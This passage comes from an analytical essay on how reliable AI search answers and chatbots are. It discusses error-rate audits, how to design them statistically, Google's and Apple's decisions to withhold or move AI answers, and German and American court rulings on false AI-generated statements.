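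The test favored ordinary search by design, because the researchers chose only excerpts for which Google listed the original article among its first three results. The test is good evidence that these tools were bad at indicating when they had failed, but it is of little use for estimating how often they misinform people who ask ordinary questions.

Refusals also complicate comparisons over time. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, tests chatbots on false claims in the news. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Most of the chatbots declined many questions about news and politics in 2024 but answered everything in 2025. A chatbot that declined half of all questions and got 36% of the rest wrong would have an error rate of 18%. If it then answered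 every question with the same accuracy, its error rate would double to 36%.

NewsGuard's audits include leading questions and requests from people trying to spread propaganda. It defends this in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by saying that real users do both. These prompts are a sensible way to find weaknesses, but they can't show how often a typical user gets a false answer.

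Support rates are also hard to compare. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of language models with web access, which found that 50% to 90% of statements were not fully supported by their sources. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims in overviews were unsupported, but they counted vague claims as supported, and "not fully supported" could include those. Adding them would raise the overviews' figure to 15.4%, which is still far lower, but the two studies used different questions.

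### The same questions in search and in chatbots

In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR published a test that is much more relevant to the thesis. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

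NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots failed to challenge a false story in 12 of 180 answers, or 6.7%. Pages of ordinary search links failed to do so in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%. The searches also produced 62 AI summaries, which failed at a higher rate than the links, so at least 10 of the summaries failed.

On these questions, AI answers shown by default were less reliable on average than chatbot answers, but their reliability varied widely between companies. Google showed an overview for 27 of the 30 questions, and most were right. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half, and most of its summaries failed. DuckDuckGo's results were in between. Bing may account for much of the gap, so the test doesn't show that Google's overviews are worse than chatbots or links.

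The scoring was also more lenient toward the links. A page of results failed only if all its relevant links gave false information, so one accurate article was enough to pass, even if a searcher would have clicked a false one above it. The chatbots still did better than the links. The finding that the summaries did worse than the links is less certain, because a summary has to get the story right in a single piece of text.

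The test used the same 30 questions for every product, which is a small sample. Google objected that the searches were "rare" and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures still gave useful context. The searches probably were rare, but that doesn't explain why products differed on identical questions.

The autumn results concern sources more than errors. In September, Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) covered a test by Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group. NPR's test suggests that reliance on state-run outlets is not limited to chatbots, since the AI answers it tested cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. None of these audits gives separate figures for AI Mode, the product that would best show whether Google's own answers become more reliable when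 people choose them.

### What an audit needs before its number can become a limit

A regulator or company could use an audit's error rate as a limit only if a second auditor could repeat the audit and get nearly the same number. That requires rules that specify several things in advance.

The sample of questions matters most. It should come from actual searches and chats, with extra questions on rare but dangerous subjects. To compare placements, auditors must ask the same questions in each one on the same day. Questions about well-known hoaxes would inflate every product's score. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues, whose work Abu-Fadel describes, found that models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed but only 76% of the others. The rules must also specify how to count refusals and missing overviews, or a company could improve its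 score by answering only easy questions.

The error rate depends almost as much on how severe a problem must be to count. Pew Research Center's *New research shows AI assistants often misrepresent news content* reports that 81% of answers in the EBU study had some kind of problem and 45% had a significant one. Suppose two products each get 50 answers wrong out of 1,000. One makes 49 trivial errors and 1 serious one, and the other makes 40 trivial and 10 serious errors. If a serious error counts as 100 trivial ones, their weighted scores are 149 and 1,040, although their error rates are identical.

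The grader makes mistakes too, and these matter most when the product is good. Suppose a grader misses 10% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 3% of right ones. A product with a true error rate of 5% would appear to have one of 7.4% (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03). A product with a true rate of 1% would appear to have one of 3.9%, nearly four times too high. An auditor who knows both of the grader's error rates can correct for them:

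**true rate = (measured rate − false alarms) / (1 − false alarms − misses)**

With a false-alarm rate of 0.03 and a miss rate of 0.10, a measured error rate of 0.0735 gives a corrected rate of (0.0735 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.05. To estimate those two rates well, people have to check hundreds of the grader's decisions, far more than the 25 overviews that Oumi checked by hand.

The margin of error determines how many answers an audit needs. Suppose the law allows an error rate of 5%, and a product passes only if its whole 95% confidence interval is below 5%. If an audit checks *n* answers and measures an error rate of *p*, the margin on either side of *p* is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

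- With 500 answers and 20 errors, the measured rate is 4% and the margin is 1.7 percentage points. The true rate could be anywhere from 2.3% to 5.7%, so the product fails.
- With 1,475 answers, the margin shrinks to 1 point. A product whose true rate is 4% would still pass only about half the time, because by chance its measured rate will often be slightly above 4%.
- To give that product an 80% chance of passing, the auditor needs about 3,200 answers.

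Those 3,200 answers have to be to different questions. Google can give a right and a wrong answer to the same search seconds apart, so an auditor should also repeat some questions to see whether an error is constant or occasional. But repeats add much less precision than new questions. Suppose the auditor asks 640 questions five times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.6. The 3,200 answers then give only as much precision as about 940 independent ones (3,200 divided by 1 + 4 × 0.6). The margin at a 4% error rate would be about 1.3 points, too wide for a product with that measured rate to pass.

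## Decisions by companies to withhold or move AI answers

If an audit shows that a product makes too many errors, the company can withhold some answers, change how they look, or move them somewhere people have to choose to visit. Google and Apple have tried all three between them, often after public criticism, but their decisions don't establish which approach works best.

### When Google shows an overview

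Google's March 2025 document on AI Overviews and AI Mode sets two conditions for showing an overview. The overview should "add additional benefit beyond what people might already get on Search", and Google should have high confidence in its quality. The threshold calculation combines these conditions, because the better the ordinary links are, the more confident Google should be before it puts an overview above them. If Google applies the same confidence threshold to every search, it probably shows too many overviews where the links are excellent and too few where they are poor. The document doesn't show whether Google varies the threshold.

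Google also tries to avoid showing overviews for "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics", and says they may not appear for breaking news. It limits them in "data voids", which are searches for which the web has little good information. Germain's hot dog contest is a fair example.

Google says it has an "even higher bar" for showing supporting information from trustworthy sources on health, money and similar topics. It doesn't say that it has to be more confident in the answer itself. Good sources only partly substitute for that confidence, since Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources had little to do with whether they supported its claims.

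Besides confidence and benefit, engagement affects whether Google shows an AI overview. Search Engine Journal reports that, according to Google's Robby Stein, the system learns to stop showing an overview for a kind of search if "no one really clicked on it or engaged with it or valued it". Low engagement is a reasonable way to find useless overviews but a poor way to find wrong ones, because people engage with wrong answers they believe.

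Google gives no numbers in the document. It doesn't explain what "high confidence" means, whether the standard is higher for a drug dose than for a film, which subjects count as sensitive, or how often it withholds an overview it could have shown. Google's *AI features and your website* gives developers a little more detail, saying that overviews often don't appear because they have to be "additive to classic Search".

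### Opt-in as a reason for tolerating errors

When Google introduced AI Mode, it wrote that the product "won't always get it right" and gave this as the reason for offering it only to people who signed up and clicked. This reasoning is close to the view that required reliability depends on where an answer is displayed. Google also expected AI Mode to answer "far more queries" than AI Overviews did.

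Google may not have set a lower threshold for opt-in use, even though AI Mode's wider range of answers suggests one. Google attributed the wider range to more advanced models, and a better model can answer more questions at the same threshold. AI Mode also showed ordinary links instead of an AI answer when confidence was low, which Google described as caution during early testing.

Google's reason for making AI Mode opt-in applies to overviews too. Google says on its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and that people can't turn them off. AI Mode has since left its trial and moved onto Google's home page. Google may well have made it accurate enough to justify the move, but it hasn't published the error rates that would show this.

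### Stricter rules for highlighted results

Google has long had stricter rules for some search results because of how it displays them. Its content policies for "search features", such as panels and carousels, bar material that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. These policies don't apply to ordinary web results. A page claiming that vaccines cause autism can appear as a link, but the policies bar the same claim from a panel.

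Google's reason, given in an account of its approach to access, is that people might see these features as more credible "because of how they're presented". A further rule specific to featured snippets is that they shouldn't contradict expert consensus on civic, historical, medical or scientific subjects of public interest. Google may also remove a snippet that accuses someone of a serious malevolent act without evidence, while leaving the source page in the ordinary results.

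This is a good precedent for making standards depend on presentation, but a weaker one for making them depend on users' choice, because the stricter rules also cover answers that a device reads aloud, and people who talk to a voice assistant have usually chosen to use one. By the same reasoning, a chatbot reply that fills the window should face strict rules too.

It's less clear how far the rules cover AI Overviews. Google says that overviews follow its general content policies and "some" of the special policies for features like featured snippets, but it doesn't say which, and overviews aren't on its list of features with their own policies. Google also says that overviews meet the standards of the rest of Search, but this mainly means that it tests them with the same human raters and side-by-side comparisons it uses for other features. Products that go through the same tests can still have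 very different error rates.

If a website's snippets repeatedly break Google's rules, Google stops showing any snippets from that site. This penalty has no obvious equivalent for AI text, because when Google's own model writes the answer, there may be no website at fault.

### The liver test searches

In March 2025, Google expanded AI Overviews for health searches, which its chief health officer, Karen DeSalvo, announced at a company event (Sherrer, 2025, *Ever Consult 'Dr. Google'?*). Less than a year later, The Guardian investigated the results. An entry dated 2 January 2026 in an incident monitor run by the OECD, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation*, records misleading advice for people with cancer and liver disease. (The OECD is an organization of mostly rich countries.)

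The liver searches were about what counts as a normal blood test result. The overviews gave lists of numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with serious liver disease could have compared their results with those numbers, decided they were healthy and skipped a follow-up appointment.

On Sunday 11 January, The Guardian reported that Google had removed the AI overviews for two exact search phrases, which asked for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". Two days later, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that both searches now returned short excerpts from ordinary results.

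Rewording the search brought the overview back. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, pointed out that "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still produced one, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). TechBriefly (2026) reports that TechCrunch tried the variants a few hours after The Guardian's report and got no overviews. Google may have widened the block by then. It had said in 2025 that it looks for fixes that help with many similar searches, but its first response here seems to have covered only particular wordings.

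Google disputed that the overviews were mostly wrong. It told Gizmodo that its own clinicians had found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that good websites supported it. Google said it works on broad improvements where overviews "miss some context", but it refused to discuss individual removals.

Google and its critics could both be right about the facts. A list of normal ranges can be correct and match its sources but still mislead a patient because of what it leaves out. If Google's confidence estimate measures only whether an answer is correct and supported by its sources, these overviews would have passed even a very high threshold. The ban on contradicting medical consensus might not have blocked them either.

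TechBriefly reports that Google still offered AI Mode for the same searches after removing the overviews. That may not have been a decision about liver tests, since AI Mode has a tab on the results page anyway. Its availability doesn't show whether AI Mode gave the same bare numbers, and neither Gizmodo nor Android Authority reports a test of the Gemini app. If AI Mode did give those numbers, Google was in effect applying a stricter standard to the answer people see by default. Someone who thinks the standard should depend on stakes would object, because a patient who clicks through to AI Mode can misread a blood test just as badly.

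The excerpts that replaced the overview could have had the same fault if they quoted numbers without context. In several cases, the top result was The Guardian's article about the removal, which served as a warning to searchers. Google still showed overviews for about a quarter of trending health searches that spring.

### Apple's news summaries

In December 2024, an iPhone notification falsely told some BBC readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Apple's AI had written the notification to summarize the BBC's alerts, and the phone displayed it beside the BBC's logo. The feature also garbled headlines from Sky News, The New York Times and The Washington Post.

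According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the broadcaster complained in December and heard nothing until January. Apple then promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries. Critics replied that a clearer label wasn't enough. Later that month, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps but displayed them in italics.

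Silicon Republic describes three changes Apple planned for the return of the news summaries. A message would warn that the feature was unfinished and could make mistakes, the text would be in italics, and people could turn off summaries for individual apps from the lock screen. These three changes help people recognize or avoid the summaries but don't make false headlines less likely, though Apple said it was also working on improvements.

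The summaries were already optional, but that did not protect the BBC or Mangione, who had no say in whether a reader's phone rewrote the news. Apple also based its decision on the alerts' subject rather than their placement, since the same AI kept summarizing other alerts on the same lock screen.

Reporters Without Borders said that Apple shouldn't bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. That means a threshold of 1, which the calculation supports only if the fallback is as good as a correct summary. For news alerts it nearly is, because without the AI people see the headlines that journalists wrote. Suppose those headlines are worth 0.9 of a correct summary, a wrong summary does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and a tenth of readers catch the error. The threshold is then 0.989, compared with 0.945 for the results page in the earlier example,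 where the links were worth only 0.5. On these assumptions, Apple should tolerate about one false summary in 90, so the demand from Reporters Without Borders was slightly too strict.

### Search and AI in American schools

The latest case began in August 2026, when Google said it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many pupils who use Google Classroom, its software for managing lessons. Within weeks, New York and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced one-year bans on pupils' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's covers every grade.

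Google backed down in early November by announcing that Search and Gemini would be "entirely off" for school pupils' accounts until administrators turned them on (Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). This was not the change the schools wanted, and Google offers no version of Search without AI. Chris Phillips, who runs its education business, told The New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" and that pupils at schools that ban AI will not have access to Search.

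Google described this as "more choice, not less". Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, disagrees, arguing that the option schools had asked for is missing. Hundreds of Google employees made a similar complaint in a petition, according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026).

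The Los Angeles school district removed AI Overviews from its devices without Google's help. Parents and campaigners spoke at a school board committee on Friday 13 November, and the overviews were gone by Monday. Ortutay and colleagues think the district probably used another company's software. Fairfax County in Virginia has reportedly developed plug-ins that also hide overviews, and Agarwal and Sen's browser extension had hidden them without breaking the rest of the page. Hiding overviews is therefore technically possible, whatever Google's reasons for not offering the option.

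Schools were mostly worried that pupils would let AI do their thinking, so this case provides little evidence about accuracy. Google plans to address that worry with a "guided learning" feature, which takes pupils through a problem in steps. The case is more useful as a warning about what counts as opt-in. A school that turns on Search because its pupils need a search engine also opts in to AI Overviews, and the pupils have no say. If the law allowed more errors in opt-in products, companies would have a reason to bundle AI with something that people can't easily do without.

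### What each response costs

Companies have at least five ways to reduce the harm from AI answers without making the answers themselves more accurate.

| Response | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | People lose right answers as well as wrong ones | Reworded searches still produce the answer, or the links repeat the error |
| Collapse it behind a click | An extra step for everyone who wants it | The visible lines contain the error, or the button hides a caveat |
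| Add a warning | Some people reject right answers | People act on wrong answers as often as before |
| Show sources first | A slower route to simple facts | People skip the sources, or trust the answer because they recognize a name |
| Move it to opt-in use | People who would benefit never find it | People arrive by accident or because they have no real alternative |

Withholding AI answers is the surest way to stop them from doing harm, but it also loses the most correct answers. Suppose that overviews about blood tests are right 95% of the time. Withholding 1,000 of them removes 50 wrong answers and 950 right ones. If everyone acts on what they read and has nothing else to go on, this is worthwhile when a wrong answer does 90 times as much harm as a right one does good (4,500 units of harm prevented for 950 units of benefit lost), but not when it does nine times as much (450 for 950).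 A company can reduce the loss by replacing the answer with something better. For the liver searches, Google could have shown a fixed note, approved by doctors, explaining that the normal range depends on the patient. To check that a removal works, a company should test dozens of rewordings of the search, since patients don't all type the phrase that a newspaper printed.

Hiding part of an answer behind a "Show more" button takes much less away from readers than withholding the answer, but it can make omissions worse. If Google had added the missing context to the liver overview below the button, many people would have read the numbers and stopped there. In August, Google began opening some overviews in full instead. It defended the change by saying that people find Search more helpful this way and "engage deeper in follow-up exploration", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI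 Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026). Helpfulness and engagement are sensible things to measure, but they don't show whether people get the right answer more often.

Warnings take the least effort of the possible responses, and their value is probably the easiest to overestimate. Putting the same notice on every answer may only make people use all of the answers a little less. Apple first proposed a label, and critics were right to object, because someone who glances at a lock screen has no reason to investigate a plausible headline under the BBC's logo. Marking specific doubtful claims has worked better in experiments, but it would suit a results page more than a one-line notification.

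The experiment by Yiwei Xu and colleagues gives some indirect support for putting sources above the AI text. A summary in the middle of the page changed attitudes less than the same summary at the top. Moving the summary down would also reduce the influence of correct answers, and it is only worth doing if the sources are good. It would not have helped in Germain's hot dog case, where the source was the false page.

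Opt-in use protects people who don't want AI answers, but those who opt in may be the most trusting, so a company shouldn't assume that they will catch more errors. The company also has to make sure that people are really choosing AI answers. Google's *Just ask anything* describes the step from an overview into AI Mode as "one fluid experience" and says that people in its tests preferred it. Even if they did, the smoother that step becomes, the less a visit to AI Mode reveals about whether someone meant to choose it.

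## Court rulings on false AI answers

Unlike the critics of Google and Apple, a court can force a company to change its product or pay. In the most important ruling on AI answers so far, LG München I, a regional court in Munich, ordered Google on 28 May 2026 to stop making a series of false claims about two publishers. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one.

### How an overview turned two publishers into a scam

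The larger publisher owns twelve brands and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google in January, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It then listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions they hadn't knowingly taken out, and included advice on what to do about it.

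The overview had confused the publishers with other companies. Its first source was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and the warning didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the first complaint, the search still produced a similar overview. After 22 days, Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

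### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

German law distinguishes between causing harm directly and contributing to harm that someone else causes. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated search engines as contributors, so they have to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule also covered its AI overviews, because they only present information from other people's websites.

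The Munich court disagreed for several reasons:

- *Wording.* The overview answered the question in its own words and arranged the material under its own headings.
- *Invention.* None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies. The court gave this reason the most weight.
- *Control.* Google chose to offer the AI, and only Google can influence the algorithms behind it.
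- *A gap in protection.* The publishers couldn't sue the websites that the overview cited, because those websites had never made the claims. If Google weren't responsible either, nobody would be.

Xu and colleagues would label the invented connection "omitted". The court thought Google could have caught it by comparing the overview with its sources, much as the researchers did in their audit.

The ruling also covers claims that had some basis online. Google submitted customer reviews that complained about unanswered letters and payment demands for bills already paid. The court held that Google had adopted these complaints by putting them into its own words, so it had to show that they were true, and anonymous reviews weren't enough to do that. A company that faithfully summarizes a false page could therefore be liable, at least when the claim damages someone's reputation.

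Freedom of expression also did little to protect Google. The court classed the claim about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is unfair. But this opinion was based on a false statement of fact, and it didn't express anyone's conviction because an algorithm had produced it. The court saw AI search mainly as a business activity and gave Google's interest in free expression less weight.

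The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. The answer did not matter to the publishers, who had complained, but checking every overview in advance would be far more work for Google than responding to complaints. The court did reject the idea that Google has to act only on obvious violations.

### Are overviews necessary?

Three of the Munich court's points bear on whether placement should affect required reliability. The first concerns why search engines were treated leniently. The Federal Court of Justice had reasoned that nobody could find anything on the internet without them, and that a duty to check every page in advance would threaten their existence. The Munich court accepted this reasoning but found that it didn't apply to AI overviews, since ordinary links already make the internet usable without them.

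This resembles the role of the fallback in the threshold calculation, except that the court treated the existence of the links as enough, without asking how good they were for this particular search.

People can also use the internet without chatbots such as ChatGPT, so a chatbot maker could hardly claim the search engine's privilege. The argument is a reason for treating AI text more strictly than links, but not for treating overviews more strictly than chatbots.

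### The front-page reader

German press law has long recognized the "front-page reader," who sees a headline at a newsstand and never opens the paper. If the headline makes sense alone and is false, a correct article inside does not protect the publisher from liability. Courts have since applied the idea to the teasers that news websites show above their articles.

The Munich court extended it to AI Overviews. An overview makes a statement that people can understand without reading anything else. The overviews about the publishers also contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check them.

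This part of the ruling comes closest to supporting the thesis. A front-page reader glances in passing, which describes someone scanning a results page better than someone questioning a chatbot. The browsing records also fit this description, since people rarely clicked an overview's sources.

But the court asked whether the text is complete in itself, and chatbot replies usually are too. They are often longer and appear with less other content around them. A court that wanted to treat chatbots more leniently would have to find that chatbot users read more critically, and the experiments so far don't show that.

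### The chance to check

At the hearing, Google argued that people can follow the links and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that being able to disprove a statement doesn't excuse the person who made it. It added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to verify them by reading all the links.

Google promotes overviews as a way to save time, which they do only for people who don't check them. Yet in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify". It also said that the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate. This may well be true, but it was no defense here, because the court was judging particular statements and not an error rate.

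### What the publishers lost, and the appeal

The Munich court granted eight of the ten prohibitions the larger publisher requested and seven of the nine the subsidiary requested. It refused both companies the same two.

One concerned a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collection agency. Using a debt collector isn't disreputable enough to make Google prove the claim, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and they hadn't. The other concerned a claim that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts dishonestly. Neither overview said this. Readers might have inferred it, but the court wouldn't ban Google from prompting an inference that readers didn't have to draw. Google has to pay 80% of the court's costs, and each publisher pays 10%.

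The disputed overviews had disappeared by the time of the ruling. The court issued the order anyway, because Google hadn't signed a binding promise not to repeat the claims and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would generate them again. The order isn't limited to Germany.

The German ruling against Google is a preliminary injunction, which protects the publishers quickly but doesn't award them damages. It isn't final. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), and there seems to be no appeal decision yet.

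### Berlin and the perfume imitations

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II, a regional court in Berlin, took a very different view of the same product. A perfume company had complained of trademark infringement because, when people asked Google for "scent twins" of its perfumes, the AI named cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers.

Unlike the Munich publishers, the perfume company argued directly from prominence, claiming that people take the AI text for Google's own because Google puts it above the ordinary results. The court rejected this argument and held that a reasonably attentive user recognizes an overview as a new format for search results, in which software summarizes what other websites contain. In the court's view, the many links make this clear, and so does the overview's position above the results it summarizes, which meant that the prominent placement counted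 in Google's favor.

The perfume company had also complained about AI Mode. The court treated it the same as AI overviews, although people see overviews by default and usually have to choose AI Mode. This is the most direct judicial comparison of the two placements so far.

A judge could accept both the Berlin and Munich outcomes, partly because the cases raised different legal questions. The Berlin case concerned trademark infringement, which requires a company to use the name in its own commercial communication, for example to advertise its goods. Summarizing a page about imitation perfumes is quite far from that. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* also notes that the Berlin summaries seem to have been reasonably faithful to their sources, whereas the Munich overviews contained invented claims.

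The Berlin and Munich courts' reasons are harder to reconcile. The Berlin court found that Google has no decisive influence over what the AI writes, while the Munich court held Google responsible because nobody else has any. The Munich court's argument seems stronger because, as The Decoder notes, the provider picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers look. Although Google doesn't write each sentence, it can set a higher confidence threshold or show no overview.

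The courts also make different assumptions about readers. The Berlin court assumes an attentive user who notices the links and understands what they mean, while the Munich court assumes a front-page reader who takes in a statement and moves on. The experiments with wrong health answers support the Munich court's assumption, since many participants believed the overview even with contrary evidence right below it. People can know that an overview summarizes other pages and still believe it, so the Berlin court's finding about what users recognize doesn't settle how much harm a false overview does.

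### Frankfurt, where Google's market position counted

An earlier case in Frankfurt came closer to making liability depend on where an answer appears. A group of doctors used competition law, which places extra duties on companies that dominate a market, to challenge an overview about penis enlargement surgery. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the court was willing to treat AI errors as a possible obstacle to competition.

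The doctors lost on 10 September 2025 because the court found that Google's AI overview, read in full, was "ultimately not false". But the court acknowledged that Google dominates search and that its overviews can hurt businesses by reducing clicks to their websites. PPC Land reports that the judges thought an objectively incorrect overview could well be unlawful on this basis.

A small company would not be liable for abuse of dominance over its chatbot's answers, because it has no dominant position. Competition law might therefore require more of an AI overview than of a chatbot. It would mainly protect businesses, such as a clinic that loses patients to a false overview, and would only indirectly benefit a reader who makes a bad decision about surgery. A chatbot that came to dominate its own market might face the same duties.

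The court was probably fair to Google in reading the overview in full, but this approach overlooks people who read only the part shown first. If the lines above the "Show more" button mislead and the correction comes below it, a court that reads everything may find no error even though many readers would be misled.

### Chatbots in Hamburg and Hamm

Two German cases suggest that chatbot makers fare no better in court than companies that show AI answers by default. If so, default display is probably not the main reason courts hold companies liable.

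On 23 September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court (LG Hamburg) ruled against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies to users from its own account on the social network X. One reply listed German organizations that supposedly depend on state funding, including Campact, a campaigning group. Campact denied receiving any state money, and xAI offered no evidence that it did. The court banned the claim.

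The court's reasoning on AI is only a few sentences long. It held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on Grok's account. Because Grok had described its statements as based on facts, the court also rejected the idea that people don't take a chatbot's claims as factual. Its reasoning did not depend on default exposure.

This case is a weaker test of the thesis than it looks because the reply was public. The person who asked chose to get an AI answer, but others could see it in their feeds without asking. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, Campact learned of the claim only because the exchange was visible on X.

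The ruling from Hamm, a city in western Germany, is a clearer test. A cosmetic clinic had put a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. When asked, the chatbot said the two doctors who run the clinic were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had completed that training. Its answers also included two specialist titles that don't exist. A consumer association sued under the law on unfair competition, and the higher regional court ruled against the clinic in May 2026.

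The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could have foreseen the answer. The judges thought a question about qualifications was entirely foreseeable for a clinic. They also pointed out that the clinic had easily fixed the problem after the complaint by adding an instruction to the model and a filter for the word "specialist". That showed the clinic had enough control to prevent the error.

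Visitors had to type a question into the chatbot to get the false answer, which is about as close to opt-in use as a case can be. The judges still held the clinic fully liable. They also considered the stakes, noting that the law sets particularly strict standards for health care businesses. The case therefore fits the rival view, that reliability should depend on the question, better than it fits the thesis.

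The judges left open whether the result would differ if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question. Adding "scam" to a company's name might count as leading, but Google itself had suggested the word. The Hamm judges allowed an appeal, and Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, expects the Federal Court of Justice to revisit the question in that appeal.

### Authorship and prominence

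| Court | AI answer | Had the reader chosen an AI answer? | What decided the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | AI Overview | No | Google had made the statement itself |
| Berlin | AI Overview and AI Mode | No for one, mostly yes for the other | Google hadn't used the trademarks itself |
| Frankfurt | AI Overview | No | The overview wasn't false |
| Hamburg | Grok's public reply | The person asking had, other readers hadn't | xAI had adopted the statement |
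| Hamm | Chatbot on a clinic's website | Yes | The statement counted as the clinic's own conduct |

Except in Frankfurt, these rulings depended on authorship, meaning whether a statement belongs to the company or to someone else. Authorship is easy to confuse with prominence because Google both writes AI Overviews and displays them prominently. A featured snippet is just as prominent, but it quotes a single website. Under the Munich court's reasoning, Google would probably not be directly liable for a false snippet, because it only displays someone else's words. It would be liable for an AI-written version of the same claim, even at the bottom of the page.

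Many of the experiments on trust would support grouping these cases differently. In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, wrong snippets misled people much as wrong overviews did later, so who wrote the text may make little difference to a reader with back pain. A distinction that works well for deciding whom to hold legally responsible can work poorly for setting a reliability standard, which depends on how much harm an answer is likely to do.

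Prominence could still matter in later cases. German courts consider the whole presentation, including a statement's position, when deciding whether a company has adopted the statement. A prominent falsehood also reaches more people, which would normally increase any damages a victim won. None of these cases involved damages for lost reputation.

Prominence also affects which errors end up in court. A publisher can search for its own name and read the overview Google shows, but it can't see a chatbot's private answers to other people. Even overviews are hard to document, since Google generates the text anew for each search. The Munich publishers proved their case with saved copies sent by email. A lack of lawsuits over private chats is therefore poor evidence that chatbots rarely produce defamatory answers.

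Some victims of very public errors don't sue. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes how an Australian newspaper credited a graphic designer for illustrating a story about the killing of a three-year-old girl. Google's AI summary then named the designer as the alleged murderer. Google quickly corrected the mistake.

### Disclaimers in Germany and the United States

German courts have so far given little weight to the argument that everybody knows AI makes mistakes. The clinic in Hamm argued that its customers would check what the chatbot told them. The judges replied that many people trust a computer's answer more because they expect machines to make fewer mistakes than humans. They added that the clinic would hardly have used the chatbot to talk to customers if customers distrusted it.

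None of these courts decided what effect a clear warning would have. The Munich court mentioned that the overviews gave no sign that they might be unreliable, which suggests that a warning might have helped. But its main point, that a speaker stays responsible for a claim even if others could disprove it, would also apply to a statement with a warning.

A state court in Georgia gave warnings much more weight in *Walters v. OpenAI*, ruling for OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could make mistakes and had at first told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it. He soon established that the claim was false and never published it. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the reply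 as fact. It also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

This kind of defense could make placement matter without any special rule for default answers. A chatbot user has opened a product that carries warnings and may have seen them many times, while someone who runs an ordinary search may never notice the small warning below an overview. If courts excuse a false statement only when a reasonable reader would have doubted it, Google should find that harder to show for overviews than OpenAI did for ChatGPT. Google could reduce this difference by making the warning more visible.

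*Wolf River Electric v. Google* could test this. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company, sued in 2025 because an AI Overview falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result, and it is seeking at least $110 million. Unlike Walters, it can point to readers who seem to have believed the false claim and acted on it. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether Google was liable.

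Other American cases have ended without resolving the question. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, and they settled in August 2025. He sued Google over similar statements two months later.

American law also requires fault, which the German orders did not. A private person or company generally has to show that the speaker was at least careless, and a public figure has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A product's general reliability could therefore matter more in an American court. If Google tests its overviews thoroughly and they rarely get such facts wrong, it has a better argument that it took reasonable care. That argument becomes much weaker once someone has reported the particular error.

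### Section 230

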